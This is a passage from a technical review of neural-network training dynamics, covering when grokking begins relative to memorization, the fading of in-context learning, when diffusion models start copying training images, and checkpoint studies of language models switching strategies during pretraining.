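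The correlation alone is weak evidence, because both sizes rise with the prime, and anything else that rises with the prime would also correlate strongly with the onset. Song and Ye therefore added the crossing point to a statistical model that already used the prime, and to one that already used the capacity estimate. It clearly improved both. Adding the prime to a model that already used the crossing point made no detectable difference. However, they had only ten data points, and they fitted and evaluated the models on the same ones. The generalization time and the delay also come from the same accuracy curves, so the prediction is not fully independent of the outcome.

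The delays near the onset were short. With p = 113, all ten networks of about 138,000 parameters had a delay, but the shortest was two epochs. Even at about 1.6 million parameters with p = 139, the shortest delay was around ten epochs. In the original grokking experiment by Power and colleagues, by contrast, generalization took roughly a thousand times as long as fitting the training data.

A delay of two epochs is also hard to explain as complete memorization followed by a switch. At 138,000 parameters, the fitted laws predict about 1,450 epochs to memorize random labels and 190 to generalize. Yet on the division task, training accuracy reached 99% before accuracy on unseen equations reached 98%. The network probably used a partly learned rule to get many of the training answers right, which it could not do with random labels. This would also explain why grokking begins at smaller sizes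 than the crossing point predicts.

The way Song and Ye measured accuracy may also have contributed to the gap. They measured training accuracy while dropout was switching off random parts of the network. Scoring the same networks with dropout turned off shortened the measured memorization times by a factor of 2 to 14, with the largest difference in the narrowest networks. Shorter memorization times would move the predicted onset to smaller sizes.

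### A predicted upper limit

Under the two laws, a 1% increase in size shortens memorization time by about γf percent and generalization time by about b percent. Extra parameters therefore speed up memorization more than generalization only if γf is greater than b, which happens when the dataset fills more than about 7% of the network's capacity. In larger networks, generalization speeds up more, so the two times could cross again. For p = 113, the second crossing would be at about 5 million parameters, far outside the range of the fit.

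A larger prime gives the network more answers to memorize and brings the two crossings closer together. To see where they meet, write x for γf and set T_mem equal to T_gen. This gives

x − b·ln x = R(p),

where R(p) collects the terms that depend only on the prime and the fitted constants. The left side has its lowest value, about 0.99, at x = b. R(p) decreases as p grows and falls below this value at p ≈ 168. Beyond that prime, the laws imply that memorization is always slower than generalization and that no network size will grok consistently. Song and Ye's 95% interval for the limit runs from 149 to 193.

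They tested the prediction on primes up to 199. The range of model sizes with consistent grokking did narrow, but it did not disappear at p = 168. All ten runs had a delay at three sizes for p = 173 and at one size each for p = 181 and p = 191. For p = 193, 197 and 199, no tested size had a delay in every run.

The apparent limit depends partly on the requirement that every run show a delay. With p = 197, eight of ten networks with about 3.3 million parameters showed a delay, though only of an epoch or two. In another test, five very wide networks with p = 149 had an average delay of 36 epochs, although at least one had none. The measured memorization and generalization times also crossed at every prime tested from 173 to 197, where the fitted laws predict no crossing. The laws therefore describe the trend but do not show where it ends.

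Consistent grokking returned when the network had less to memorize. Song and Ye reduced the training share of the p = 197 table from 50% to 40%, 30% and 25%. In sets of five runs, grokking began at about 760,000, 210,000 and 107,000 parameters, respectively. A smaller dataset is faster to memorize, so memorization can come first in a smaller network.

### Limits of the division experiments

The gap between predicted and actual onset varies with the task and the training settings. For modular addition and multiplication, grokking began about 60% below the predicted size, and without weight decay it began about 74% below. Song and Ye conclude that every new setting needs its own calibration.

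Song and Ye could not make the comparison for some settings. They could identify both the crossing and the onset in only 2 of 25 cases when they varied the number of layers from two to ten, and in only 5 of 15 cases when they varied the size of the starting weights. The main results therefore describe wider networks and provide little evidence about deeper ones. All the tasks were modular arithmetic, and they do not know how to define a generalization time for natural data.

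### Earlier evidence that size speeds up memorization

Before Song and Ye, Davies, Langosco and Krueger (2023) showed in *Unifying Grokking and Double Descent* that grokking can appear as transformers get larger, also on modular division. They attributed it to the network learning memorizing and generalizing patterns at different speeds. *Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) extended the circuit-efficiency account to different combinations of model and dataset size, including cases where a network partly generalizes before it has memorized everything. Song and Ye's contribution was to measure the two times separately and use them to predict the onset of grokking.

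Larger language models also memorize faster. In *Memorization Without Overfitting* (2022), Tirumala, Markosyan and colleagues trained models with 125 million to 13 billion parameters. They counted a word as memorized if the model ranked it most likely, given the surrounding training text. Among models trained to predict the next word, larger ones needed fewer passes through a dataset of about 103 million tokens (words or parts of words) to memorize 90% of it. This also held when the models used the same learning rate. Larger models also memorized more before they began to overfit.

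The one exception was filling in hidden words in the same dataset, where larger models were slower at lower thresholds and faster only above roughly 60–70%. On a much larger dataset of about 39 billion tokens, larger models were faster in both tasks at every threshold tested.

Song and Ye's law could explain this, because the same text fills a smaller fraction of a larger model. But the two measures of memorization differ. A language model can often predict a word from grammar or general knowledge without having stored the passage, and as Tirumala and colleagues point out, their measure can also be read as accuracy. A network can fit random labels only by memorizing them. The language model results therefore show that larger models fit their training text faster, but not how much of the gain comes from storing particular passages.

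### When memorization is the slow solution

Singh and colleagues compared networks of different sizes in their 2023 experiments and did not find that ICL faded sooner in larger ones. It should have faded sooner if faster memorization were all that mattered in transience.

Depth had no consistent effect on ICL, which rose and then faded at every depth tested. The rate of decline was similar across depths, and peak ICL accuracy was lower with 18 layers than with 12.

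In wider networks, ICL reached a higher peak and then declined more gently, the opposite of the simple prediction. To find out why, Singh and colleagues trained networks on data that only one method could solve. Extra width consistently improved learning from stored labels, but not ICL, so the networks that were better at memorizing also kept ICL for longer. Singh and colleagues suggest that the two solutions compete less in a wider network because it has more room in the residual stream, the running list of numbers to which every layer adds its results.

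These comparisons used only two random seeds per setting and relied on the ordinary ICL test, which is a poor guide to the crossover. The gentler decline is therefore evidence that the ability to learn from context lasts longer, but it does not show that the crossover happens later.

In 2025, Singh and colleagues noticed that ICL faded much more slowly in the 12-layer network than in their two-layer network, but the networks also differed in ways other than size. The larger one had MLPs and saw eight labelled images per context instead of two. It also learned to process the images during training, while the smaller one received images already processed by a fixed, pretrained network. The 2023 experiments had found that ICL fades faster with fixed inputs, so this difference could explain part of the gap.

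Size can also determine whether ICL appears at all. A one-layer network never acquired it on this task. Two-layer networks without MLPs acquired it only if they could learn their own code for each position in the sequence, whereas the 12-layer networks acquired it with a fixed code. Singh and colleagues suspect that a fixed code makes it harder for a small network to learn to attend to the previous item.

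### How many tasks a larger network can memorize

The Markov-chain experiments suggest that model size also has a different effect. When the number of training chains exceeds an upper threshold, the network appears to keep the general transition rule however long it trains. Gibson and colleagues asked which parts of the memorizing subcircuit determine this threshold.

That subcircuit encodes each pair of neighbouring states as a list of numbers. It averages these lists over the sequence to form a "task vector", which identifies the chain. A decoder then combines the task vector with the current state to predict the next one. Gibson and colleagues built a simplified model with only these parts and varied the length of the task vector and the number of hidden layers in the encoder and decoder. This simplified model cannot form the induction head that transformers use for the transition rule.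 Its threshold is the number of chains at which its training loss is no longer lower than that of the transition rule.

The threshold rose roughly exponentially with the length of the task vector, as long as that length was below 100, the number of entries in a ten-state transition table. Removing one of the decoder's two hidden layers cut the threshold by a factor of ten, while adding a second hidden layer to the encoder hardly changed it. Identifying the chain therefore seems easier than turning its identity into the right probabilities. Two networks with the same number of parameters could have very different thresholds, depending on where those parameters are.

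A higher threshold should make ICL more likely to fade. Suppose a change in architecture doubled the upper threshold from 7,000 to 14,000 chains. With 10,000 chains, the transition rule would last in the original network but eventually fade in the new one. With 4,000 chains, the wait would be about 11 times shorter in the new network, since it is proportional to (K₂ − K)^(−2), provided nothing else in the formula changes. Gibson and colleagues measured the effect of architecture only in the simplified model, so they have not shown that the wait changes this way in a full transformer.

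Extra size does not always favour memorization in this model. With a task vector of about 100 numbers or more and enough training chains, the same subcircuit learned to read transition statistics from the task vector and predict correctly for new chains. With few chains, it memorized them even when the vector was long enough to hold the whole transition table. The amount of varied data therefore helps determine which solution a large network learns.

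### From memorization speed to the crossover time

A network can memorize much more slowly once it has ICL than it would without it. In Nguyen and Reddy's minimal model, ICL slows memorization to about e^(−w) times its normal rate, where w is the strength of the context's contribution. Suppose a larger network would memorize three times as fast as a smaller one without ICL, but its ICL settles at w = 6 instead of 5. The larger network's stronger ICL slows memorization by a further factor of 2.7, so it memorizes only about 10% faster than the smaller one.

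Faster memorization can also prevent ICL from forming, rather than make it fade sooner. If a larger network memorizes its labels first, there is no crossover. Whether this happens depends on how much size also speeds up ICL, and the 2023 comparisons showed no consistent benefit of width for ICL alone.

Once the network has memorized its labels, the strength of any weight penalty may still limit how fast ICL declines. If the two solutions compete for shared components, a larger network may have room to keep both for longer. A larger network could therefore memorize faster and also lose ICL later, as the width experiments seem to show.

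A direct test would apply Song and Ye's method to the handwritten-character task. At each width, researchers would time ICL and memorization in separate training runs, then use the swapped-label test to find the crossover when both solutions are available. The 2023 experiments included the separate runs but did not compare them with a crossover time.

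## Do the models hold beyond the toy tasks they were built on?

A model of a small task can carry over to a larger one in its order of events, where one solution governs the output early and another takes over. It can also carry over in its scaling laws, such as how fast memorization time grows with the amount of data, and in its mechanism. A shared mechanism is harder to establish because different mechanisms can produce similar curves. The best evidence from outside the small tasks comes from image generators. They show the same order of events and some of the same scaling, but their mechanism seems to differ from the one that removes in-context learning (ICL).

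### Why an image generator can end up copying

A diffusion model generates an image by starting from random noise and removing it a little at a time. In training, the network receives mixtures

a × (training image) + b × noise,

where a² + b² = 1, and has to predict the noise. The loss is the average squared error of its predictions.

With a finite training set, the lowest possible loss belongs to a network that treats the training images as the only images that exist. Its estimate of the clean image is a weighted average of the training images, and each one's weight is proportional to

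e^(−r²/(2b²)),

where r is the distance between the noisy input and that training image multiplied by a. Suppose there are two training images, at squared distances of 1 and 2. The nearer one gets 73% of the weight when b² = 0.5 and 99.995% when b² = 0.05. As the noise disappears, the estimate therefore settles on the nearest training image, and the network produces a copy.

A generator with the lowest possible training loss only copies its training data, so copying is eventually preferred whenever the network has the capacity for it. A classifier, by contrast, can fit every training label and still do well on new inputs. *Double Descent and Malign Overfitting in Diffusion Models* (2026) connects the two cases through the number of noise samples paired with each training image. Overfitting can be harmless with one sample per image, as in ordinary regression, but it is harmful with many, as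 in practice.

### A window that widens with the data

In *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025) trained networks with about 4 million weights on sets of 128 to 32,768 small greyscale photographs of faces. They judged quality by comparing the statistics of generated and real images. They counted a generated image as a copy if its nearest training image was less than a third as far away as the second nearest.

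Good samples appeared after about 100,000 training steps, however many images the training set contained. Copies appeared after about 300 steps per training image. Between these two times, quality stayed level and the network made no copies, so training could stop at any point without losing either quality or novelty. For two of the training set sizes, the figures give the following windows:

| Training images (n) | Good samples from step | Copies from step | Length of window |
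|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 100,000 | 307,000 | 207,000 |
| 16,384 | 100,000 | 4.9 million | 4.8 million |

With sixteen times as many training images, the window between when samples become good and when copying starts is about 23 times longer. By the same arithmetic, the window closes at about 330 images, and with fewer than that, copying starts before the samples are good. In one run with 1,024 images, the network made no copies at 190,000 steps, but 47% of its samples were copies by 1.62 million steps, which fits these estimates.

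Copying could start later with more images because each one is used less often in a given number of steps. To test this, Bonnaire and colleagues trained on sets of 128 to 512 images and used the whole set in every step, so that each image appeared equally often whatever the size of the set. The number of steps before copying began still grew in proportion to the number of images.

This is the same order of events as in the transience of ICL, with memorization as the slow solution. The scaling is similar but steeper than in Nguyen and Reddy's networks, which needed time proportional to K^0.7 to memorize K items.

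### Two speeds from one set of weights

In networks half and twice as wide, the time needed to produce good samples and the time before copying began were both inversely proportional to width. A network twice as wide should therefore produce good samples after about 50,000 steps and start to copy 1,024 images after about 154,000. The window between the two is half as long, but it disappears at the same training set size. The image networks were compared at only three widths, and in Song and Ye's experiments on modular division, extra size sped up memorization and generalization by different factors.

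To explain the two times, Bonnaire and colleagues analysed a two-layer network with a random, fixed first layer. Training changes only the output weights, so the training equations are linear and can be solved exactly. Each independent combination of output weights approaches its final value at a rate set by an eigenvalue of the matrix that describes how the first layer's p features vary together on the noisy training data.

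When p is much larger than n, the eigenvalues fall into two separate groups. The large ones do not depend on n, and the combinations they govern learn what the training images share with new ones. The small ones govern the details of individual training images. At low noise, the time to learn those details is roughly proportional to

p / (√(p/n) − 1)².

The linear law is an approximation that holds when the training set size n is far smaller than p. Doubling n from p/100 to p/50 lengthens the time by a factor of 2.2, but doubling it from p/4 to p/2 lengthens it by a factor of 5.8.

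Above n = p, the model lacks the capacity to memorize however long it trains, but it still overfits a little, with a test loss slightly above the training loss. Bonnaire and colleagues expect a similar threshold for the face networks but did not locate it. With 32,768 images, the two losses were still close after 11 million steps. But at 300 steps per image, copying should begin only at about 9.8 million steps, and the run ended too soon after that to show whether serious overfitting would develop.

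In this account, a network memorizes when the slow components add image-specific detail to a function it already computes, without needing a separate subcircuit or a weight penalty. This is similar to Turnbull and Simon's view of early ICL as unfinished memorization. But the theory assumes normally distributed data, so it explains little about how a network learns the structure of a face.

### Replications and a dispute over batch size

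Favero, Sclocchi and Wyart (2025), in *Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing*, found the linear law independently. It held for image networks with about 500 million weights, for a text generator that fills in masked characters, and for the image generator Stable Diffusion when they continued its training on a small set. In their explanation, each of the n training images makes up 1/n of the data, so the pull towards its individual details is 1/n as strong and takes at least n times as long to have an effect. The general part of the solution receives a signal from every image, so its learning time does not depend on n.

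In *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization*, Marion and Wu (2026) confirmed the linear law on small colour photographs. Larger networks, with up to 201 million weights, started to memorize sooner but produced better samples before that point.

The studies disagree about how the onset depends on batch size, the number of images used in each step. Marion and Wu found that the number of steps before the onset was inversely proportional to batch size. A batch of 128 would then need an eighth as many steps as a batch of 16, and the total number of images processed would determine the onset. Favero and colleagues report that the number of steps determines it and that batch size hardly matters. The full-batch experiment by Bonnaire and colleagues supports Favero and colleagues, because its onset depended on n, which it would not have done under Marion and Wu's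 rule.

Marion and Wu used the Adam optimizer, whereas the face networks were trained with ordinary stochastic gradient descent. This difference probably does not explain the conflict, because Bonnaire and colleagues also saw a linear delay with Adam and full batches on synthetic data.

A figure such as 300 steps per image applies only to one training setup. Wang and colleagues trained two transformers of similar size on the same black-and-white images, one as a diffusion model and one to predict the pixels in sequence. In both, memorization time grew roughly in proportion to the number of images. But according to their fitted formulas, with 4,096 images, memorization would begin at about 460,000 steps in the diffusion model and 6,700 in the pixel-predicting model.

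### Test error that falls, rises and falls again

Differences in how fast a network learns features can also explain epoch-wise double descent, in which test error falls, rises and falls again within one training run. Pezeshki, Mitra and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-scale Feature Learning Dynamics*, studied this in a linear model trained on the outputs of another linear model. Test error rises when the model begins to overfit the fast features while only starting to fit the slow ones, and it falls again as the model learns the slow features.

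A small calculation gives the same shape. Suppose each feature contributes

e^(−2rt) + v(1 − e^(−rt))²

to the test error, where r is its learning rate and t is training time. The first term is the part of the feature the model has not yet learned, and the second is the error from fitting noise, which ends at v. Let v be 0.5 for a fast feature and 0.1 for one that the model learns 1,000 times more slowly. The total starts at 2, falls to 1.33 as the model learns the fast feature, and rises to 1.49 as that feature overfits. It then falls again and ends at 0.6.

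The fast feature keeps its full strength here, including the noise it has absorbed, and the second descent comes entirely from the slow feature. Double descent therefore supports the idea that features are learned at different speeds, but not that some mechanism removes an early solution.

The explanation also does not cover every curve of this shape. In Marion and Wu's experiments, the quality of generated images improved, worsened and improved again during training. This happened whether they compared the samples with training images or unseen ones, so they concluded that ordinary overfitting was not the cause. They also checked whether the network learned to remove different amounts of noise at different speeds, but found no meaningful pattern. The cause is still unknown, and the effect did not appear in similar experiments on ImageNet, a larger collection of photographs.

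### Two-step reasoning over stored facts

Grokking has a closer counterpart in language-like tasks. From the facts that Anna's mother is Beth and that Beth was born in Rome, a network could infer that Anna's mother was born in Rome. *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* (2024) describes transformers trained from scratch on artificial facts, including both basic facts like the first two and inferred facts like the third. The networks learned to make new inferences reliably without writing out the intermediate step, but only long after they had fitted the training data.

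How fast the networks improved depended on the ratio of inferred to stored facts in the training data and hardly at all on the total number of facts. Circuit efficiency, Varma and colleagues' explanation of grokking, suggests why. With 1,000 stored facts and a ratio of 3.6, a network that memorizes everything has to hold 4,600 facts. A network that applies the rule has to hold only the 1,000 stored facts, or 2,000 if it keeps a separate copy for each step. At a ratio of 18, memorizing everything requires holding 19,000 facts, while applying the rule requires no more than before. Doubling the number of stored facts at a fixed ratio doubles both totals, so the comparison hardly changes.

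In modular addition, the rule requires a fixed weight norm, so every additional example increases its advantage. Here, storing more facts increases the weight norm that both solutions require. The order of events is the same as in modular arithmetic, and the mechanism may be too, but critical dataset size is no longer the right measure. Counting facts is also only a rough substitute for comparing the weight norms of the two solutions.

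*Grokking in the Wild* (2025) extends the approach to real-world facts by adding artificial examples. It gives ratios of about 3.6 for slow generalization and up to 18 for faster generalization. It defines the ratio separately for each relation, such as "mother of", so a dataset with a high average ratio could still contain relations for which the network never learns to make inferences.

### More than two solutions

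The small tasks mostly involve a memorizing solution and a single general one. Natural data have structure at many levels, and a network may learn only some of them. Favero and colleagues studied this with strings generated by an artificial grammar, which builds symbols into larger and larger units much as a language builds words into phrases and sentences. Learning the rules up to level ℓ takes about

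v × m^(ℓ+1)

training strings, where v is the number of different symbols and m is the number of ways to expand each one. With v = 16 and m = 3, this comes to 432 strings for two levels and about 11,700 for all five.

A diffusion model trained on 1,024 strings from a five-level grammar learned the rules of the two lowest levels. The strings it generated obeyed the rules of the two highest levels only after it had begun to copy its training strings. On a simpler grammar, which takes about 4,096 strings to learn, a network trained on 16,384 strings learned all the rules before it copied any strings.

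The linear law for memorization holds in these experiments, but a single crossover time no longer describes the run. Before it starts copying, the network learns a series of partial rules, which may not include the complete rule.

### Solutions that share weights or leave errors behind

Nguyen and Reddy's minimal model has separate weights for each solution, but in the theory for image generators, a single set of weights produces two learning times. Different learning times therefore do not require separate subcircuits. The minimal model's predictions about how one solution slows the other are less reliable.

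Wang and colleagues' experiments with black-and-white images test these predictions in both directions. Each image has 36 pixels divided into groups, and every group must contain an even number of black pixels. With groups of six pixels, the diffusion model never learned the rule from 1,024 or 2,048 images, because memorization came first, but it did learn the rule from about 4,000 or more. This resembles the threshold in Nguyen and Reddy's task, although Wang and colleagues varied the amount of data and did not directly change the speed of either solution.

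The prediction fails in the other direction. In the minimal model, memorization slows down greatly once ICL has formed, but the diffusion model began to memorize after a similar number of steps whether or not it had learned the rule. This is probably because ICL brings the training loss close to zero, while knowing the rule does not. With groups of six pixels, about a billion images obey the rule, so a network that has learned only the rule can still lower its loss by learning which 4,096 of them it was trained on. If so, learning the general solution first delays memorization only when that solution removes most of the training error.

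### Fewer passes through the data

In the face experiments, each batch normally contained 512 images. At 300 steps per image, the network had trained on each photograph about 150,000 times before it began to copy. Large generators train on each image far less often. If the same rule held for a billion images, copying would begin after 300 billion steps. Marion and Wu conclude that early stopping, combined with the linear law, largely explains why generators trained on large datasets do not memorize them.

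That conclusion holds for a dataset as a whole but not for every image in it. Leading image generators reproduce some of their training images, although under the linear law memorization should begin only long after training ends. *Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples* (2026) measures when each training example is memorized, defined as the first training step at which it appears among the generated samples. Typical examples appear before rare ones, and the network reproduces parts of examples before it reproduces any in full.

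If training never repeats an example, there is no fixed set of examples that the network could memorize to minimize the objective, so the comparison of final solutions does not apply directly. This matters most for language models, which may see much of their pretraining text only once.

### No clear line between memorizing and generalizing

In the pixel task with groups of three, only four patterns have an even number of black pixels. A network that has memorized those four patterns has learned the rule, and it can combine them into about 17 million different images. Wang and colleagues found that new, valid images consisted mostly of groups that appeared in the training set. But for groups of up to 12 pixels, 4,096 training images contain nearly every valid group, so a network that had learned the rule perfectly would also produce mostly groups from the training set.

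Diffusion models can also overfit without copying their training images. Latourelle-Vigeant, Chewi and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization, memorization, and overfitting for diffusion models*, analysed very wide networks whose internal features hardly change in training, trained on about as many images as each image has pixels. The test error is lowest early in training. The training loss later goes to zero because the network fits a narrow region around each training image, but the generating process almost never enters those regions, so for a long time the network produces neither realistic new images nor copies. Copying begins much later. At best, these networks can generate a normal distribution with roughly the right correlations between pixels, so this phase may be longer or shorter in practical generators.

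Training images can also influence the output well before the network makes exact copies. *Biased Generalization in Diffusion Models* (Garnier-Brun, Biggio and colleagues, 2026) repeated the face experiment with 1,024 images but trained separate networks on sets with no photographs in common, then generated images from the same starting noise. The networks' outputs became more alike at first, then diverged while the test loss was still falling. Near the lowest test loss, some generated faces shared features with their nearest training image, although fewer than one in 1,000 met the definition of a copy. Favero and colleagues had concluded from a similar experiment that such networks stay nearly identical until memorization begins.

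Garnier-Brun and colleagues attribute the divergence to the order in which networks learn features. Any large enough sample of faces gives the same coarse features, but learning the finer ones takes more data than the training set contains. The network approximates the finer features from the examples it has, which improves its predictions for new faces but also makes its output more like the training images. In synthetic data with several levels of structure, the phase in which both effects occur was long with 5,000 examples and negligible with 70,000.

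Something similar happens in larger networks. Kaiser and Kollmann (2026), in *Beyond Sample Copying*, tested generators trained on ImageNet and found that they removed noise more accurately from training images than from unseen ones. The gap grew with training time and model size. The images taking shape during generation also became relatively more similar to the training set, without becoming less similar to unseen images. These results don't contradict the finding that exact copying comes later with more data, but a generator stopped at its lowest test loss may already depend on its particular training images.

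## Do language model checkpoints show early solutions being displaced?

Checkpoints are copies of a network saved during training. Researchers can test each one as they would a finished model and compare how answers to the same question change during a run. But developers usually publish only the final weights. *Learning is Forgetting* (2026) describes the shortage of intermediate checkpoints as a major challenge for research on pretraining, the long first stage in which a language model learns to predict text.

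Most studies therefore use the same few model families. The Pythia models range from 14 million to 12 billion parameters and were trained on about 300 billion tokens. They have a checkpoint every 2 billion tokens and extra ones near the start. The OLMo-2 models have 1 to 32 billion parameters and were trained on 4 to 5 trillion tokens. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) used both families because their checkpoints are relatively dense. It also used OLMo 3 and two LLM360 models, Crystal and Amber. Apertus, another recent family, also has public checkpoints and training data.

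### Four tests

A falling score is weak evidence that a model has replaced one solution with another. A convincing case would pass four tests:

1. The early behaviour rises during training.
2. It later falls while the training loss is still improving.
3. Another behaviour takes over on the same inputs.
4. An intervention, such as switching off attention heads, ties both behaviours to identified parts of the network.

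The second test rules out a training run that is going wrong, and the third rules out a decline into guessing. The fourth is needed to tell a solution the model has lost from one it has merely stopped using. The two-layer network that Singh and colleagues studied in 2025 passes all four tests, since they could disable its heads and swap layers between checkpoints. No study of language model pretraining appears to have passed all four yet.

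### Word frequencies and short phrases

Early in training, a language model's predictions follow simple word statistics. A unigram model predicts each token from its overall frequency, and a bigram model predicts it from the token just before. In *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024) built both kinds of model from Pythia's training data and used them to generate long sequences. They measured how well each Pythia checkpoint predicted these sequences.

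On unigram and bigram text, the loss fell to a low point between steps 64 and 256, rose until about step 1,024, and then fell again. The low point came earlier on unigram text. The curves hardly varied between random seeds. On text generated from three-token or four-token statistics, the loss never rose, although on three-token text it levelled off at about the same stage.

The rise in loss shows that the models had begun to predict structure that real text has and the artificial text lacks. They may still have retained the bigram statistics. The later fall probably comes from in-context learning. In early checkpoints of Pythia-12B, the loss was about the same at every position in a sequence. After step 8,000, it fell from earlier to later positions in each bigram sequence, as it would if the model were inferring the statistics from the sequence itself. Belrose and colleagues describe this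 evidence as correlational.

In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) found a similar order in natural sentences. They analysed 1,418 checkpoints, including some from two non-transformer architectures, Mamba and RWKV. For each checkpoint, they estimated how strongly a word's predicted probability depended on its frequency, on the statistics of five-word sequences, and on its similarity in meaning to the surrounding words.

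The influence of frequency rose first, then fell as the influence of the five-word statistics grew. Both influences act on the same words, so this comes close to passing the third test. But frequency never lost all its influence, since late checkpoints still gave common words more probability than the five-word statistics justified. Michaelov and colleagues also cite evidence that bigram subcircuits persist throughout training in transformers but seem to become less effective, so the early solution looks mostly outgrown.

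Larger models moved further from the simplest statistics. Even so, the three measures together explained at least half of the variation in predictions at every checkpoint after the first few dozen steps, or after the first 128 steps in the smallest model.

### Three ways to compare two countries

The clearest sequence of behaviours in ordinary language models appears when they answer questions such as "Between France and Brazil, which country is larger?" A model could name the country it saw more often in training, the one in a particular position in the question, or the one that is larger. Yik Siu Chan, Huang and colleagues tracked all three strategies in *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026). At each checkpoint, they fitted a statistical model to predict the language model's choices from word frequency, position and the true values. They then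 left out each factor in turn and measured how much less accurate the predictions became.

The first models had 163 million parameters and were trained on natural text mixed with example comparisons. When the examples made up 0.1% of the data, all three strategies appeared in turn. The influence of frequency peaked at about step 200 and had faded by step 1,000. Position then dominated, and the correct comparison began to emerge at about step 2,500. With 0.01% examples or none, the models kept relying on position. With 1%, they went straight from frequency to the correct comparison.

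OLMo-2 models, which trained without added examples, also relied on position first. The 32-billion-parameter model began to compare correctly after about 400 billion tokens, and the 13-billion one after about 1 trillion. The 1-billion and 7-billion models never learned the task and kept relying on position.

The tests on the largest model covered nine kinds of comparison, each asked in two directions, such as "larger" and "smaller". At the first checkpoint, after 9 billion tokens, name frequency was the dominant factor in 15 of the 18 variants. These included eight of the nine "smaller" variants, where choosing the more common name is usually wrong, so early success at the task cannot explain the result.

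This study passes the first three tests, because one strategy gives way to another on the same questions. It does not pass the fourth, because Yik Siu Chan and colleagues did not intervene on parts of the network. They did change the training data, and showed that an even spread of country names weakens the frequency phase. Some of the frequency strategy remained late in training, when the small models were still more accurate if the right answer was the more common name.

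*The Geometry of Contextual Relations* (2026) examined ten checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B as the model answered questions about people in a short text. Early in pretraining, the model's internal representation of a question switched from encoding the named person to encoding the order in which the text mentioned people. The researchers tested this by editing the representation and checking whether the answers changed accordingly, with random edits for comparison. But the switch came before the model could use the order of mention to find the right fact, so one working method did not replace another.

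### Attention heads that change roles

Language models also contain induction heads, which find earlier text that matches the current text and copy what followed it. Function-vector heads output a representation of the task shared by the examples in a prompt, such as giving a word's opposite. Adding that output to the model's computation can make it perform the task even when the prompt has no useful examples.

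Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, tracked induction heads and function-vector heads through eight checkpoints of seven Pythia models. To score a head for induction, they gave the model a sequence of 50 random tokens twice and measured how much the head attended to the token it should copy. For the function-vector score, they shuffled the answers in a prompt's examples, replaced the head's output with its average on unshuffled prompts, and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose.

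Induction heads appeared at about step 1,000 of 143,000, after roughly 2 billion tokens. Function-vector heads appeared at about step 16,000, after roughly 34 billion tokens. Many of the eventual function-vector heads had scored highly for induction earlier in training, and their induction scores fell as their function-vector scores rose, while no heads changed in the opposite direction.

Yin and Steinhardt tested which heads the finished models depended on by replacing the outputs of selected heads with averages. Removing function-vector heads sharply reduced accuracy on tasks with ten examples in the prompt, even when the researchers kept any that were also strong induction heads. In models with more than 1 billion parameters, removing induction heads that were not strong function-vector heads reduced accuracy little more than removing random heads did.

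One explanation is that learning induction helps the model learn the function-vector method, which then replaces it. Another is that these heads do both jobs, which lowers their induction scores. Yin and Steinhardt consider the second explanation less likely, because heads with only the function-vector role were also important.

In either case, other heads continued to perform induction, and average scores among the best induction heads levelled off or declined only slightly. In most of the models, removing induction heads still reduced the improvement in prediction between the 50th and 500th tokens of a text more than removing function-vector heads did. Accuracy on prompts with examples kept rising throughout training. The evidence therefore shows individual heads changing roles while ICL improved, unlike in small networks, where ICL faded. To test the stepping-stone idea, researchers would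 have to remove induction heads during training and see whether function-vector heads still formed.

### Abilities that get worse

Some scores fall during pretraining. Michaelov and Bergen (2023), in *Emergent Inabilities?*, tested eight Pythia models on 12 tasks at eight checkpoints between 4 billion and 300 billion tokens. The largest model got worse on eight tasks. On five of these, scores fell across the Pythia family, and faster in larger models.

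In one of the five, the prompt asks for a quotation that ends in "heavy" and begins "Absence makes the heart grow". The right answer is "heavy", but the familiar quotation ends in "fonder". This resembles stored information overriding the context. The early model need not have had a better method, because a model that has not yet memorized the quotation has little reason to choose "fonder". The study fails the first test because it shows a decline without a clear earlier rise. It also did not examine the mechanism.

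Michaelov and Bergen also chose tasks on which larger models were already known to do worse, so the results do not show how common such declines are. Each model size had only one run, so some changes may be peculiar to that run. Scores can also vary from one checkpoint to the next without any lasting change, so a single low score is not enough to establish a loss. *Instability in Downstream Task Performance During LLM Pretraining* (2025) documents such fluctuations in a 13-billion-parameter model even during the last 20% of training.

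### In-context learning over trillions of tokens

The best evidence on in-context learning (ICL) in long runs shows repeated reversals. Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, tested checkpoints of OLMo 3 and Apertus on prompts where a shallow pattern and the underlying task lead to different answers. In one test, the prompt contains 32 arithmetic problems whose answers happen to be 1, 2, 3 and so on. The answer to the next problem is not 33, but a model that continues the pattern gives 33.

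The 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model scored 81% on this test after 2.17 trillion tokens, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion. Wen and colleagues call such changes mode-hopping. Researchers who tested only the first two checkpoints would have found a complete loss of the ability, and those who tested only the first and third would have found almost no change.

Another of their tests closely resembles the swapped-label test for small networks. The prompt shows film reviews with the labels reversed, so praise is labeled "negative" and criticism "positive", and the model has to label a new review. The models moved back and forth between following the examples and using the labels' ordinary meanings. On one set of reviews, small models consistently kept the ordinary labels, while larger ones often followed the examples.

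Several checks make random noise an unlikely explanation for the swings. Scores on ten common datasets remained stable. A single further training step hardly changed the answers, even at a high learning rate. Averaging the weights of five checkpoints reduced the swings but did not remove them. Wen and colleagues suggest that general and shallow subcircuits compete for limited capacity and that recent training data determine which one wins. In a preliminary experiment, they continued training one checkpoint on data selected to favour either pattern-matching or the underlying task. Each selection stabilized the behaviour in the intended direction, whereas random data did not.

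This is evidence that the data has an effect, but it does not identify the competing subcircuits. It also counts against a single crossover, since the supposedly displaced behaviour returns within tens of billions of tokens. The reversals need not happen on all tasks at once. Across checkpoints, scores on two sets of film reviews with reversed labels correlated at only 0.43.

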